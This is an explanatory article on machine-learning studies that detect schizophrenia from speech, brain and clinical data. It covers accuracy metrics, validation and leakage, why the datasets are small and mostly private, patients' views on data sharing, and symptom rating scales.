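# Small and private datasets in machine-learning research on schizophrenia and related conditions: effects on accuracy and reproducibility

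## What do these studies measure, and how is their success scored?

Schizophrenia is a mental illness that involves psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. It affects about 23 million people, or 1 in 345 worldwide, according to WHO's fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025). Researchers train machine-learning models to recognise the illness, or to rate its severity, from recorded speech, video, brain scans and clinical records. Published accuracies are mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Clinicians do not yet use speech features to diagnose the illness, according to *Speech analytics across the schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In most of the speech studies, a single team recorded a few dozen patients, and other researchers cannot obtain the recordings.

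### Symptoms and diagnosis

Psychiatrists sort the symptoms into groups. *Schizophrenia*, Keshavan's entry in the MSD Manual, describes positive symptoms as distortions of normal functions. They include delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence, and hallucinations, most often voices. Negative symptoms are losses of normal functions. People answer in only a word or two, stop showing emotion in their faces, and lose interest in others. Disorganisation shows in odd behaviour and in speech that rambles or jumps between topics, sometimes until nobody can follow it.

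Some symptoms are noticeable in speech. A person with poverty of speech says fewer words on a recording, and a disorganised answer looks disjointed in a transcript. *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis* (Landon, 2026) also lists a more monotonous tone and longer pauses. Delusions and hallucinations are harder to detect from speech unless the person talks about them.

Doctors diagnose schizophrenia from a person's history and symptoms, because no laboratory test can confirm it. Keshavan gives the usual criteria: at least two characteristic symptoms, one of which must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech, with a decline in work or social life and at least six months of continuous illness. Doctors use blood tests and brain scans to rule out other causes, such as a tumour or drug use. They also have to distinguish schizophrenia from related conditions such as schizoaffective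 disorder and the shorter-lived schizophreniform disorder. Many research teams pool these conditions as "schizophrenia spectrum disorders". Either way, a model has to match a clinician's judgement.

### One speech study, step by step

Rajher, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis*, built a classifier for Slovene speakers. They recruited 58 patients through psychiatrists at a Ljubljana clinic and 68 healthy controls through announcements at the university's computer science faculty. The groups matched on age and gender but not on education. Most controls had a bachelor's degree, while the most common level among patients was high school, a gap the team attributes to the illness. All the patients were on stable doses of antipsychotic drugs, so the training data included no untreated patients.

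Recruitment rules affect who is included in every sample of this kind. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* studied 104 patients and 101 controls in Japan, and psychiatrists left out anyone for whom taking part would be a substantial burden. This rule is humane, but it probably excludes some of the most unwell patients.

For the recording, each Slovene participant sat at a computer and spent one minute saying words that begin with L, then another minute naming animals. Most teams prefer conversation or storytelling to word lists as the elicitation task, the activity used to get participants to speak. *Neurophysiological dynamics related to perception, action, and language in schizophrenia* used a 20-minute protocol with seven parts, including a personal story, a picture description and a dream report. Even with a fixed protocol,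 tasks can differ between participants. *Taking a look at your speech* covers 227 people with psychosis and 92 controls, but its untreated and acutely unwell patients did only three minutes of picture description.

A person or a speech recogniser then has to transcribe the audio. Rajher and colleagues ran three speech recognisers and used a language model, GPT-4o, to remove stray remarks and correct obvious errors. Even after that clean-up, the best system transcribed only 75 percent of words correctly for controls and 52 percent for patients. Teams that record interviews often correct the software's transcript by hand and delete the interviewer's sentences, as the team with the 20-minute protocol did.

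The researchers compute features from the audio and transcript, which are numbers the model receives instead of the raw recording. The Slovene study had 58, covering pauses, invented words, pitch and voice quality, plus age and gender. The clearest difference was pace. In the animal task, controls produced 0.36 phrases per second and patients 0.19. The longest silence filled 20 percent of the minute for controls and 44 percent for patients. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 such measures, from word counts to the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences. Few of them did better than counting words or measuring sentence length.

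The last step is the classifier, a program that learns from people with known diagnoses which feature values go with which group. Rajher and colleagues tried several algorithms on three sets of features. The best was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns one curve per feature and adds up the contributions to give a probability of schizophrenia. Anyone with a probability of 0.5 or above is classified as a patient. The model correctly classified 44 of the 58 patients (a sensitivity of 0.76) and 59 of the 68 controls (a specificity of 0.87). Its reported accuracy was 0.82, with an F1 score of 0.79 and an AUC of 0.90.

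### Other data and other tasks

Studies of brain data work the same way, except that a scanner or scalp electrodes replace the microphone, and the features describe brain anatomy, blood flow or electrical rhythms. Teams that study brain data can more often use data that others collected. Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia develop explainable AI for mental illness diagnosis* (2026) describes a James Cook University group that trained its models on open-access recordings of brainwaves (EEG). Video studies measure face and body movement, usually alongside the voice.

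Clinical notes differ more, because doctors write them while caring for patients and nobody performs a task for the researchers. The datasets can therefore be far larger. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists an American text collection that covers 41,000 people. However, a note may already contain the doctor's opinion, and a model can then find the diagnosis in the wording.

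Researchers give their models one of three tasks, whatever data they use. One of these is diagnosis, which means sorting people into groups, such as patients and controls. The labels are coarse because each person gets a single category.

Symptom scoring means estimating how a clinician would rate a particular symptom. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026) estimated eight items of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) for 453 patients from ten countries. On this scale, a clinician rates each of 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. Some teams use speech from the rating interview itself, as in *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings*, so the model's estimate and the clinician's rating are based on the same conversation. That paper proposes testing speech from separate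 interviews as well.

Prediction studies try to forecast an outcome, such as whether a person at clinical high risk, with mild or brief psychotic symptoms, will develop a psychotic disorder, or whether a patient will respond to a drug. Prediction requires follow-up and tends to be harder than distinguishing patients from healthy controls. In *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis*, Figueroa-Barra and colleagues studied Spanish speakers, and their models separated people in a first episode of psychosis from healthy controls with 91 percent accuracy. A review, *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, gives their accuracy as 77.5 percent for predicting which first-episode patients would later be diagnosed with schizophrenia.

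Some studies of high-risk people diagnose a present state rather than predict later illness. The model in *CHiRPE* (2026), for example, distinguishes people at clinical high risk from healthy controls, so its accuracy does not measure whether it could predict who later becomes ill.

### The scores, from one table

Suppose a model has sorted 40 people, of whom 10 are patients and 30 are controls.

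| | Model's answer: patient | Model's answer: control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patients | 6 | 4 |
| 30 controls | 3 | 27 |

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 6 plus 27 out of 40, or 82.5 percent.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients whom the model recognises: 6 of 10, or 60 percent.
- Specificity is the share of controls whom it correctly leaves alone: 27 of 30, or 90 percent.
- F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "patient" answers that are right (6 of 9, or 67 percent). It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, and comes to 0.63 here. The 27 controls whom the model sorted correctly play no part in it.
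- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher probability from the model than a randomly chosen control. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

The AUC can't be calculated from the table, because the table records only which side of the cut-off each person fell on. Of the 300 possible pairs of one patient and one control, the table shows which person scored higher in 174. Depending on the other 126, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96.

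The other scores also depend on the cut-off. One Slovene patient with mildly disorganised speech got a probability of 0.30 and so counted as healthy. A cut-off of 0.25 would have identified this patient, at the risk of labelling more controls as ill. Sensitivity would rise, and specificity would fall or at best stay the same.

Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, the score from always choosing the larger group. Calling all 40 people healthy would give 75 percent accuracy, which makes 82.5 percent look much less impressive. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, a review, cites an interview study by Chakraborty and colleagues with 79.49 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 66.67 percent. In the *CHiRPE* data, 83.6 percent of the labels are "high risk", so that is the baseline.

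Precision depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. It was 0.83 in the Slovene study, which had almost as many patients as controls. WHO estimates that 0.43 percent of adults have schizophrenia. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would pick out about 33 of the 43 people with schizophrenia among 10,000 adults, along with nearly 1,300 people without it, so only one in 40 of those it picked out would have the illness. Rajher and colleagues propose their tool as support for psychiatrists, who see a much higher proportion of people with psychosis, but the two-group design does not show what the precision would be among those patients either.

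Symptom scoring needs a different measure because the answer is a number. He and colleagues use the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Their per-patient errors ranged from 0.86 to 1.54 points on the seven-point items. R-squared measures how much better the estimates are than giving everyone the average rating, with 0 meaning no better and 1 meaning perfect. The error for odd mannerisms and postures was low, at 0.88, because most patients score near the bottom of that item and almost any low guess comes close. R-squared for that item was only 0.07.

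### Cross-validation, external validation and leakage

A model's score on the people it was trained on doesn't show how well it will work on others, because a flexible model can memorise its training data. With little data, researchers usually use cross-validation, in which they train on part of the dataset, test on the rest, and repeat until everyone has been tested. Rajher and colleagues trained on 125 people, tested on the one left over, and did this 126 times. *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, a Dutch study, held back a tenth of the data each time (ten-fold cross-validation) and reached 86.2 percent accuracy.

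Landon describes that result as a test on new patients whose recordings the program had not heard. Each tested recording was new to the model in that round, but it came from the same study, with the same recruitment and procedure, and cross-validation cannot reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. The Slovene recordings may have such a flaw. The patients were recorded at the clinic and the controls at the faculty, so a model could get part of its score by telling the two rooms apart, and the held-out people were recorded in those same rooms. The team evened out the loudness and kept only voice features it considered robust to the room, but it concedes that the recording environment may still confound the result.

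External validation is the stronger test. Researchers take the finished model and run it, unchanged, on people from a different study, site or period.

Either kind of test becomes unreliable if there is leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. This can easily happen when a dataset includes several recordings of the same person. *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) uses 140 interview sessions from 39 people. If sessions like these were split at random, most people would appear in both the training and test data, and a model could recognise the voice instead of the illness. Splitting by person prevents this by keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set. The *CHiRPE* team did this with 943 transcripts from 581 people, as did He and colleagues with 6,664 clips from their 453 patients.

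Choosing a model by its test results causes a subtler form of this problem. He and colleagues compared their candidate models on the test set and kept the one with the lowest error for each symptom. The training and test clips stayed separate, but the selected models' scores are partly due to luck with those particular patients, and their error would probably be somewhat larger on new patients.

### Reproducibility, replicability and generalizability

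People use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter a lot when data are private, meaning that only the team that collected the data can use it.

Reproducibility means obtaining the same result from the same data and code. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia*, a study of Hebrew interviews, reports a best accuracy of about 90 percent. The researchers published the value of every feature for each participant, so others can train a classifier on those values and check whether they get the same accuracy. Without the audio, however, others cannot check whether the values themselves are correct.

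Replicability means getting a consistent result when a study is repeated with new data. Stein and colleagues compared German and Russian speakers, who had been given different speaking tasks by different teams. In both groups, people who produced less speech tended to have more severe symptoms. The best simple measure in German was sentence length, with a correlation of −0.28 with the total PANSS score, and in Russian it was word count, at −0.35. These correlations are weak but consistent across two unrelated samples. They may not be specific to psychosis, since the Russian patients with depression differed from controls on much the same measures.

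Generalizability is how well a finished model performs on people and settings unlike those it was trained on. He and colleagues tested their model on five new patients from a local study. Errors for most symptoms were no worse than about 1.6 points, but the error for hallucinations rose from about 1.5 points to 3.2. Clinicians had rated these patients between 3 and 5 for hallucinations, while the model rated all of them between 0.9 and 1.5, at the bottom of the scale. Three of the five spoke Catalan, which was absent from the training data, but the model did no better on the two Spanish speakers. One possible reason is that the 48 patients from Spain in the training data averaged only 1.19 for hallucinations, so the model may have learned to associate their way of speaking with low ratings.

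## How small and how closed are the datasets, and why?

Mandal and colleagues searched Google Scholar and two indexes of computer-science papers, and kept 89 datasets of real clinical data on mental illness. They sort these by who may use them. Anyone can download public data. Researchers who want restricted data have to apply, often with ethics approval and a stated purpose, and accept conditions on use. Private data stay with the institution that collected them, which may give a few trusted collaborators access.

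Of the 89 datasets, 36 include people with schizophrenia. The breakdown below comes from a row-by-row count of the review's main table, and its participant numbers include healthy controls.

| | Text, audio or video | EEG or MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 22 | 14 |
| Public | 1 | 11 |
| Restricted | 3 | 2 |
| Private | 18 | 1 |
| Fewest people | 7 | 28 |
| Median | 59.5 | 233.5 |
| Most people | 41,000 | 2,030 |

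Seventeen of the 22 text, audio and video datasets have fewer than 100 people. Iter and colleagues worked with 14, Bedi and colleagues with 34, Hong and colleagues with 39, and Wawer and colleagues, in Poland, with 94. The number of patients is smaller still, with a median of about 30 across the 21 datasets where the review separates patients from controls. The review counts only five of Bedi and colleagues' 34 participants as ill.

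The set of 41,000 people is the American collection of hospital notes, and the review doesn't report how many of them had schizophrenia. The other 21 sets together include about 2,200 people, barely more than the largest brain-scan collection alone. Half of the 22 sets come from the United States, and only one covers more than one country.

The brain datasets appear to be much larger and more open than the speech and text datasets, although their total sizes slightly overstate the advantage. The largest, from Japan, has 2,030 participants, but only 159 have schizophrenia. The median among the 12 brain datasets with a breakdown of participants is about 70 patients, still more than twice the median for speech and text.

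### Recordings are not people

Some speech datasets seem larger than they are because they include several samples from each person. Hong's dataset has 201 samples from 39 participants, and a Canadian one has 22 samples from seven patients. Repeated samples show how a person's speech changes over time, but they provide very little information about how other patients speak.

He and colleagues found datasets of similar size when they searched for studies that estimate individual symptoms from speech. Of the 14 studies, 11 had fewer than 50 patients with schizophrenia, one had 65, and two had more than 100. Their own corpus has 453 patients, more than any other of its kind, but they reached that size only by pooling recordings that ten centres had made between 2005 and 2026. The largest contribution was 108 patients, from Türkiye, and half of the centres contributed 40 or fewer. The corpus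 contains about 69 hours of speech.

### What the inventories miss

A second review, *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower count. It found 45 free-text datasets, such as interview transcripts, essays and clinical notes. It reports that five cover schizophrenia or first-episode psychosis, compared with 33 for depression, but its table has six rows that name schizophrenia.

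Both numbers are probably too low. The team searched for depression, anxiety and suicide, along with general phrases such as "mental disorder", but not for schizophrenia or psychosis. They also left out papers that used only audio or video. They did follow references back to older datasets, which could still have led them to schizophrenia datasets.

Only two of the six, Wawer's and Aich's, are also among the 22 in the first review. Each review therefore missed most of the datasets the other found, and the true number must be well above 22. Private datasets are the easiest to miss, because a team that doesn't intend to release its recordings may describe them only in a methods section. The private share is therefore probably higher than 18 in 22.

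The reviews also disagree about access. *Towards Intelligent Clinically-Informed Language Analyses of People with Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia* (Aich, Quynh and colleagues, 2022) analysed language from 644 people. Mandal and colleagues list the data as public, while Puspo and colleagues say that users must sign a data use agreement. Depp, a co-author of that paper, laid out a plan for what appears to be the same project in *A Novel Dataset for Speech Analysis in Serious Mental Illness*. The plan was to transcribe the recordings, remove identifying details, and deposit the data in the archive of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH).

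That archive required a team to get permission before it released another collection of such data for *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* (2025). "Restricted" therefore seems the better label for the Aich data. If so, none of the 22 speech and text datasets is open to everyone.

One review lists the Polish interviews as private, and the other lists their availability as unknown. Half the entries in the table by Puspo and colleagues have unknown availability, usually because the original paper doesn't make it clear. A researcher who wants such data has to write to the authors, who may not reply.

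Access to a dataset can also end. The first review lists a Turkish collection of recordings, from 46 people with bipolar disorder and 49 controls, as restricted. According to *The Official Webpage for Turkish Audio-Visual Bipolar Disorder Database*, the consent forms and ethics approval allowed use only until 31 December 2022, more than two years before the review appeared, and the team can no longer share the recordings.

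### Why the samples are small

Recruitment is slow even at a specialised clinic in London, Ontario. Cho, Balles and colleagues (2026), in *The DISCOURSE in psychosis (London Ontario)*, recorded 109 patients and 60 controls between November 2021 and April 2025, about four people a month. Participants answered questionnaires about drug use and daily functioning, took short cognitive tests, had a symptom interview and completed a seven-part speech protocol. A year later the team asked everyone to repeat everything, and 92 patients and 52 controls came back.

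The team also excluded patients whose psychosis resulted from a substance use disorder, anyone with an active dependence in the past year, and anyone with a neurological disorder that affects speech. The ethics approval didn't allow the team to advertise payment as a reason to take part, though they gave participants up to 50 Canadian dollars for the inconvenience.

The other collection took even longer. Bhullar, El Mouslih and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSY*, wanted speech from people in a first episode of psychosis before medication could change it. They approached those patients within a week of referral and recorded them after less than 14 days of lifetime antipsychotic treatment. That left little time to recruit and record people who may have been frightened, confused or in hospital. From April 2017 to October 2025 the team gathered 199 participants, including controls and people at other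 stages of illness. Each session produced about three minutes of speech, so the 258 sessions hold roughly 13 hours. The protocol also included a 75-minute brain scan.

Both teams warn that their patients came mostly from one treatment programme and so were already engaged in care. A larger sample from the same programme would still leave out people who are not engaged in care.

A clinician or trained rater has to assess each patient's symptoms. In the drug trial behind *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings*, the PANSS interviews held before treatment averaged 39 minutes. That is a lot of skilled time, and many teams rate only part of the scale. Cho and colleagues rated ten of the 30 items, and Bhullar and colleagues rated eight.

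Researchers then have to prepare the recordings. The Slovene study found that speech recognisers make far more mistakes with patients than with controls, so researchers can't rely on the software's transcripts without checking them. Both Canadian teams checked every machine transcript by hand against the audio. He and colleagues didn't use transcripts, but trained annotators still had to cut the interviewer's voice out of the recordings.

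Recordings accumulate much faster when somebody else is already paying for the interviews, as in the drug trial. Its staff routinely recorded interviews in 2018 and 2019, and the researchers later processed 825 of the recordings, from 212 people. These total about 490 hours, seven times the speech in the ten-centre corpus, although the 490 hours include the interviewer's questions. The microphones were poor and stood at very different distances from the speakers, so the researchers could count words and time pauses but couldn't measure the voice itself.

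Samples from large research programmes also shrink before analysis. AMP-SCZ is a multinational project on people at risk of schizophrenia, and the NIMH archive shares its data only with permission. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* started with data on 901 of its patients. Of these, 409 had an interview transcript and a symptom rating from the same day, and the main analysis used only the 348 of them who spoke English.

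### Why the recordings stay where they are

Cost explains why a team records 40 people instead of 400, but not why nobody else can use the recordings. Two position papers take up that question, both written by people who want more sharing. *The importance of sharing patient-generated clinical speech and language data* (Fraser, Linz and colleagues, 2019) is by computational linguists and a memory-clinic researcher. *Is Collaborative Open Science Possible With Speech Data in Psychiatric Disorders?* (Palaniyappan, Alonso-Sanchez and MacWhinney, 2022) comes from within the field. Palaniyappan is the psychiatrist who led the two Canadian collections, and MacWhinney runs TalkBank, an archive where researchers deposit recordings of speech.

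**Consent.** Many older consent forms never mentioned data sharing, so researchers can't legally or ethically release the recordings. They can ask participants for new consent only if the original form allowed further contact, and Fraser and colleagues point out that some participants may have moved away or died by then. An ethics board can sometimes waive the need for new consent. Palaniyappan and colleagues argue that new studies can avoid the problem with a form that names qualified researchers as future users and lets participants withdraw their data later.

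**Privacy law.** In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the transfer of identifiable data to other countries. A team can send recordings abroad if the EU has approved the destination's data protection, if a special agreement exists, or if the recipient accepts standard contract terms. With informed consent, scientists may share even identifiable data for research when anonymous data wouldn't serve the purpose, provided they replace names with codes and limit what they keep. In practice, sharing requires paperwork for every partner. The Helsinki Early Psychosis Study, for example, requires a separate agreement and a local ethics approval for each collaboration, according to the data statement in *Neurocognition and Social Cognition Predicting 1-Year Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis*.

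In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information. A clinician who records patients during treatment may face stricter rules than an academic who records volunteers, and a breach can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence. Professional codes of ethics can add further restrictions. This matters for schizophrenia research because the people with access to patients are usually clinicians.

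Mandal and colleagues say that audio and video datasets are private mainly because a voice or face identifies a person directly, whereas researchers can delete names from a spreadsheet. They add that combining types of data increases the privacy risk, because one type can reveal what researchers have removed from another.

Someone who already suspects who is speaking in a recording needs only one other recording of that person to check, and many people have posted videos of themselves online. Palaniyappan and colleagues therefore understate the risk when they answer ethics boards that worry a recording amounts to a "voiceprint", like a fingerprint. They argue that nobody could identify a speaker this way without a national database of voices to compare against. The Canadian protocol also asks participants about their work, an important event in their lives and how their mental illness began,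 so someone who knew the person might recognise the story from the transcript alone.

Teams can partly reduce the privacy risk by bleeping out names, sharing transcripts without audio, or blurring faces. Liu and colleagues, who studied Chinese speakers, kept the voice recordings on a password-locked server and removed identifiers from the dataset they made public. Fraser and colleagues suggest asking about general topics instead of personal history. Each of these measures loses some information. Without audio, other teams can't measure pitch or pauses, and a picture description contains less of the personal narrative in which delusions and disorganised thinking tend to appear.

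Local ethics boards decide what these laws and principles mean in practice, and they don't agree. Some demand that teams remove all identifying details even when participants have consented to sharing and the archive requires a password. Many others allow password-protected video if the consent is adequate. A project with several sites has to satisfy all of its boards. The ten-centre corpus falls under many separate ethics approvals, and some of its sites weren't allowed to record participants' race or ethnicity. The local investigators could contribute their data for a joint analysis, but the site-specific approvals and consent terms bar the team from releasing the recordings, so He and colleagues published the trained models instead.

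Responsibility for protecting participants' privacy falls mostly on whoever releases the data. Columbia University's review board decided that the AMP-SCZ analysis wasn't human-subjects research because the archive had already removed identifying details.

The drug company Karuna Therapeutics sponsored the trial with the 825 interviews, and another company, Signant Health, recorded them on its own tablet platform. The researchers who analysed the speech worked mainly for a third company, Brooklyn Health. Their software ran on Signant's servers, and only the computed measures, such as words per minute, left those servers. *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings* makes its code public but not the audio, which it describes as protected health information, and it invites requests for access.

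Privacy is a good reason for this arrangement, but probably not the only one. The team plans to train models on further trials from the same drug programme, and a company that holds hundreds of hours of rated interviews has data its competitors lack. Public institutions have similar interests. *HUPA*, a paper about a Spanish collection of disordered voices, lists intellectual property and the cost of long-term upkeep among the reasons that most voice-disorder databases have never been shared outside the centres that made them.

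Researchers have career reasons not to share their data. Preparing recordings for others to use takes weeks, and universities rarely count this work towards promotion. Researchers also fear that a competitor will publish from their data before they do, or that others will find mistakes. Fraser and colleagues cite the implicit association test in social psychology, where a re-analysis of the data challenged the original conclusions. These fears are rational for the individual, even though the field would benefit from finding the errors.

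*Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (Mancini, Tanevska and colleagues, 2024) observes that machine-learning researchers concentrate on building and evaluating models and pay less attention to collecting data. A new classifier is easier to publish than a well-documented set of recordings.

Researchers do have some incentives to share data. American funders such as the National Institutes of Health increasingly require it. TalkBank lets contributors hold back their data for a period, such as two years, and asks later users to cite the collection. Fraser and colleagues cite studies in which sharing raised citation rates, but in the table compiled by Puspo and colleagues, datasets under agreements or other restrictions receive more citations per year than public ones. That difference may not be due to openness, because many of the public sets are in Chinese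 and none of the public English ones comes from a clinic.

Neither position paper measures how much each obstacle to data sharing matters. Fraser and colleagues' evidence on career motives comes from studies of other fields, including a survey of academic geneticists. Schizophrenia researchers plausibly behave the same way, but a team that cites ethics may also be withholding data because it hasn't finished using them, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

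### Why brain scans are easier to share

There are 11 public brain datasets and one public speech dataset. The usual explanation, which has a lot of truth in it, is that a listener can recognise a person's voice but not their brainwaves. An EEG recording contains no words or personal history. An MRI head scan captures the shape of the face, but software can remove the face and leave the brain intact. Disguising a voice, however, changes the pitch and voice quality that many speech models rely on.

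The data type can't fully explain which datasets are public, though. In the same review, six of the seven schizophrenia datasets that it classes as EEG are public, but only four of the ten EEG datasets that cover depression alone are. If EEG data were harmless to share, depression researchers would presumably release more of theirs. Mandal and colleagues note that some teams keep EEG private because they fear it could leak personal information.

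Speech data can be made public. Three Chinese depression datasets of audio and transcripts have been carefully anonymised and are open to anyone, and the largest covers nearly 12,000 people. TalkBank has collected recordings of people with conditions including aphasia (language loss after brain damage), autism and stuttering, and has dealt with all six of the barriers that Palaniyappan and colleagues describe. TalkBank often restricts access by password, but it still shares much more than most schizophrenia teams do.

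Part of the difference is probably habit and organisation. Several of the public schizophrenia scan collections come from projects that set out to build a common resource, and the scans are stored in fairly standard files. Speech teams use different tasks, microphones, transcript formats and diagnostic rules, which makes their data less useful to others even when they are willing to share. This point recurs in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of the ethical and legal literature. Teams that expect little use of their recordings have little reason to do the paperwork needed to share them.

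The counts may exaggerate the contrast. The reviewers searched for datasets used to train AI, and many papers train AI on public brain scans. Hospitals surely hold many private scans that don't appear in any list.

### The case for keeping recordings closed

Schizophrenia carries a heavy stigma, and a leaked recording could do lasting damage because it links a recognisable voice to a psychiatric diagnosis, and perhaps to an account of delusions, drug use or family conflict. Fraser and colleagues say that participants worry most about insurers and employers. They also say that patients who expect disclosure may give inaccurate answers or avoid medical care altogether.

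Public release is also irreversible. An archive can delete a participant's file on request, but not the copies that others have already downloaded. The right to withdraw, which ethics boards normally require, therefore means much less for public data than for restricted data, and participants may not realise this when they sign. Researchers also find it hard to explain harms that nobody can yet foresee, which *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* describes as a particular problem for new types of data such as voice. Ten years ago, few people would have thought to warn participants that software might one day imitate their voices from a short recording.

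The other worry is misuse, and Mandal and colleagues are concerned about commercial mental-health apps without clinical oversight. Clinicians who collected speech to improve care may reasonably object to its use for profit, and people other than doctors would want a tool that claims to detect psychosis from a phone call. Palaniyappan and colleagues, one of whom runs TalkBank, say no one has ever misused data from its databases, though misuse by a vetted user might go undetected. Still, this long record across several conditions supports controlled access over fully open or fully closed data. The two Canadian collections follow this model. A committee approves each researcher, and companies get no access.

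Most of these arguments are against public release. They are much weaker against sharing the data under an agreement with a named researcher at another university, since that would give patients little more reason to worry than the original study did.

### What patients say

Researchers often make claims about patients' views on data sharing without having asked them. The interview study *Views on sharing mental health data for research purposes* notes that institutions limit access to medical records partly because they presume mental health data to be especially sensitive, and that it is unclear whether people with mental illness agree. Fesl, Lang and colleagues (2026), who held focus groups in Germany for *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, still found too little research on patients' views.

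Existing surveys suggest that most people are willing to share their mental health data for research. *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing* reports a survey of 2,187 users of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), about half of whom had experienced mental illness. Some 89.7 percent were willing to share mental health data, compared with 92.8 percent for physical health data. People who were more satisfied with the NHS were more willing, and people with a history of mental illness were more willing than those without after adjustment for satisfaction. Willingness was significantly greater among people with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, personality disorder and bipolar disorder. Schizophrenia is not among these conditions, possibly because few respondents had it.

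Young people in another British survey, some with a history of self-harm, wanted conditions on the sharing of mental health data. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, 77 percent strongly agreed that they should have the right to opt out, and 67 percent that an organisation they trust should hold the data. About 11 percent strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use NHS mental health services if they knew researchers would see their data. People don't always do what they predict in a survey, but if one in nine did stay away from care, the harm would outweigh the benefits of a good deal of research.

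Despite these figures, Mandal and colleagues may be right that consent to public release is hard to obtain because people fear misuse. The surveys asked about the use of medical records for research in a health service that most respondents know. Someone who would let a scientist read their notes might still refuse to let anyone download a recording of their voice. People who distrust institutions are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about data, and suspicion of others is a common symptom of psychosis, so the surveys may well miss the patients with the strongest objections.

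None of these surveys asked people with schizophrenia about recordings of their own speech. Palaniyappan and colleagues suggest designing speech studies together with patients, who would review their own data and choose how much anonymity they want. A team that ran its studies this way would also learn how many people agree to share their audio, how many only the transcript, and how many neither.

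## What do the labels record, and what can be learned from them?

To turn recordings into training data, someone labels each one, and the model learns to reproduce those judgements. The labels also limit what researchers can claim about the model. If the only labels are "patient" and "control", the model learns whatever separates those two groups, even if the recordings contain much more information.

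### From a diagnosis to a single sentence

| Label | Who assigns it | Time | What a model trained on it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A psychiatrist, often before the study begins | None if the clinic supplies it, up to 6 hours for a thorough research diagnosis | This person resembles the patients in the sample more than the controls |
| Total severity score | A trained rater | 30 to 60 minutes of interview | The illness as a whole is more or less severe |
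| Subscale score | The same rater | The same interview | One group of symptoms is more or less severe |
| Single symptom item | The same rater | The same interview | One symptom is more or less severe |
| Marked passage | An annotator who reads the transcript or note | Grows with the length of the text | The symptom appears in this sentence |

The six-hour figure comes from *Formal Thought Disorder and Self-Disorder*, for which an experienced psychiatrist interviewed each patient over two or three sessions. Severity scores also require an interview, but the rater scores each item before adding up the total, so a team that reports only the total already has the item scores. Marking passages takes extra work because someone has to go through the text line by line.

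Most datasets label people only by diagnosis. By a count of Mandal and colleagues' table, researchers have used 12 of the 22 speech, text and video datasets on schizophrenia only to sort people into groups, five to estimate a score on a rating scale and five for other analyses. They have used none of the 14 brain datasets to estimate scores. Some datasets have finer labels than this count suggests. The University of Maryland recordings, for example, come with symptom scores, but the table lists them as a classification set.

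### The main rating scales

Kay and colleagues built the PANSS in the 1980s from all 18 items of an older scale, the BPRS, and 12 items of another. It has seven positive items, seven negative items and 16 items on general psychopathology, such as anxiety. Each item has seven possible scores, from absent to extreme, and each score has a written description. One positive item is "conceptual disorganisation", for thinking that wanders or doesn't hold together.

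The **Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)** now often has 24 items, also rated from 1 to 7. Its suspiciousness item covers the belief that other people mean harm.

The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen wrote the SANS for negative symptoms and the SAPS for positive symptoms. Both scales divide each symptom into several items. Poverty of speech is a SANS item, and derailment, in which a speaker slides from one topic to another, is a SAPS item.

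Andreasen's Thought, Language and Communication scale (**TLC**) covers only formal thought disorder, a breakdown in the coherence of a person's speech rather than in their beliefs. Its 20 items include tangentiality, or answering a question off the point. The raters for *Disembodied Language in Early-Onset Schizophrenia* scored the scale from about 30 minutes of conversation, rating each item from 0 (absent) to a maximum of 3 or 4, depending on the item.

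Raters score the Thought and Language Index (TLI), which includes an item for peculiar word usage, from a fixed task. In *Widespread cortical thinning, excessive glutamate and impaired linguistic functioning in schizophrenia*, participants talked for one minute about each of three pictures. In *Structural correlates of formal thought disorder in schizophrenia*, a single rater scored the transcripts without knowing who was a patient, which is rarely possible for a clinician who interviews patients in person.

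These scales overlap less than their names suggest. In *What is being measured by formal thought disorder scales?*, Sreeraj, Voppel and colleagues (2026) broke 15 scales down into 56 distinct signs, none of which appears in all 15. They measured the overlap between two scales as the number of shared signs divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.24, and the highest was 0.61, between the TLC and the SANS/SAPS pair, which have the same author. The same term can also mean different things in different scales. Tangentiality in the TLC is closer to "crosstalk" in another scale, which uses "tangentiality" for something else. Models trained on different scales to detect thought disorder may therefore have learned to detect different signs, and teams that used different scales can't simply merge their ratings.

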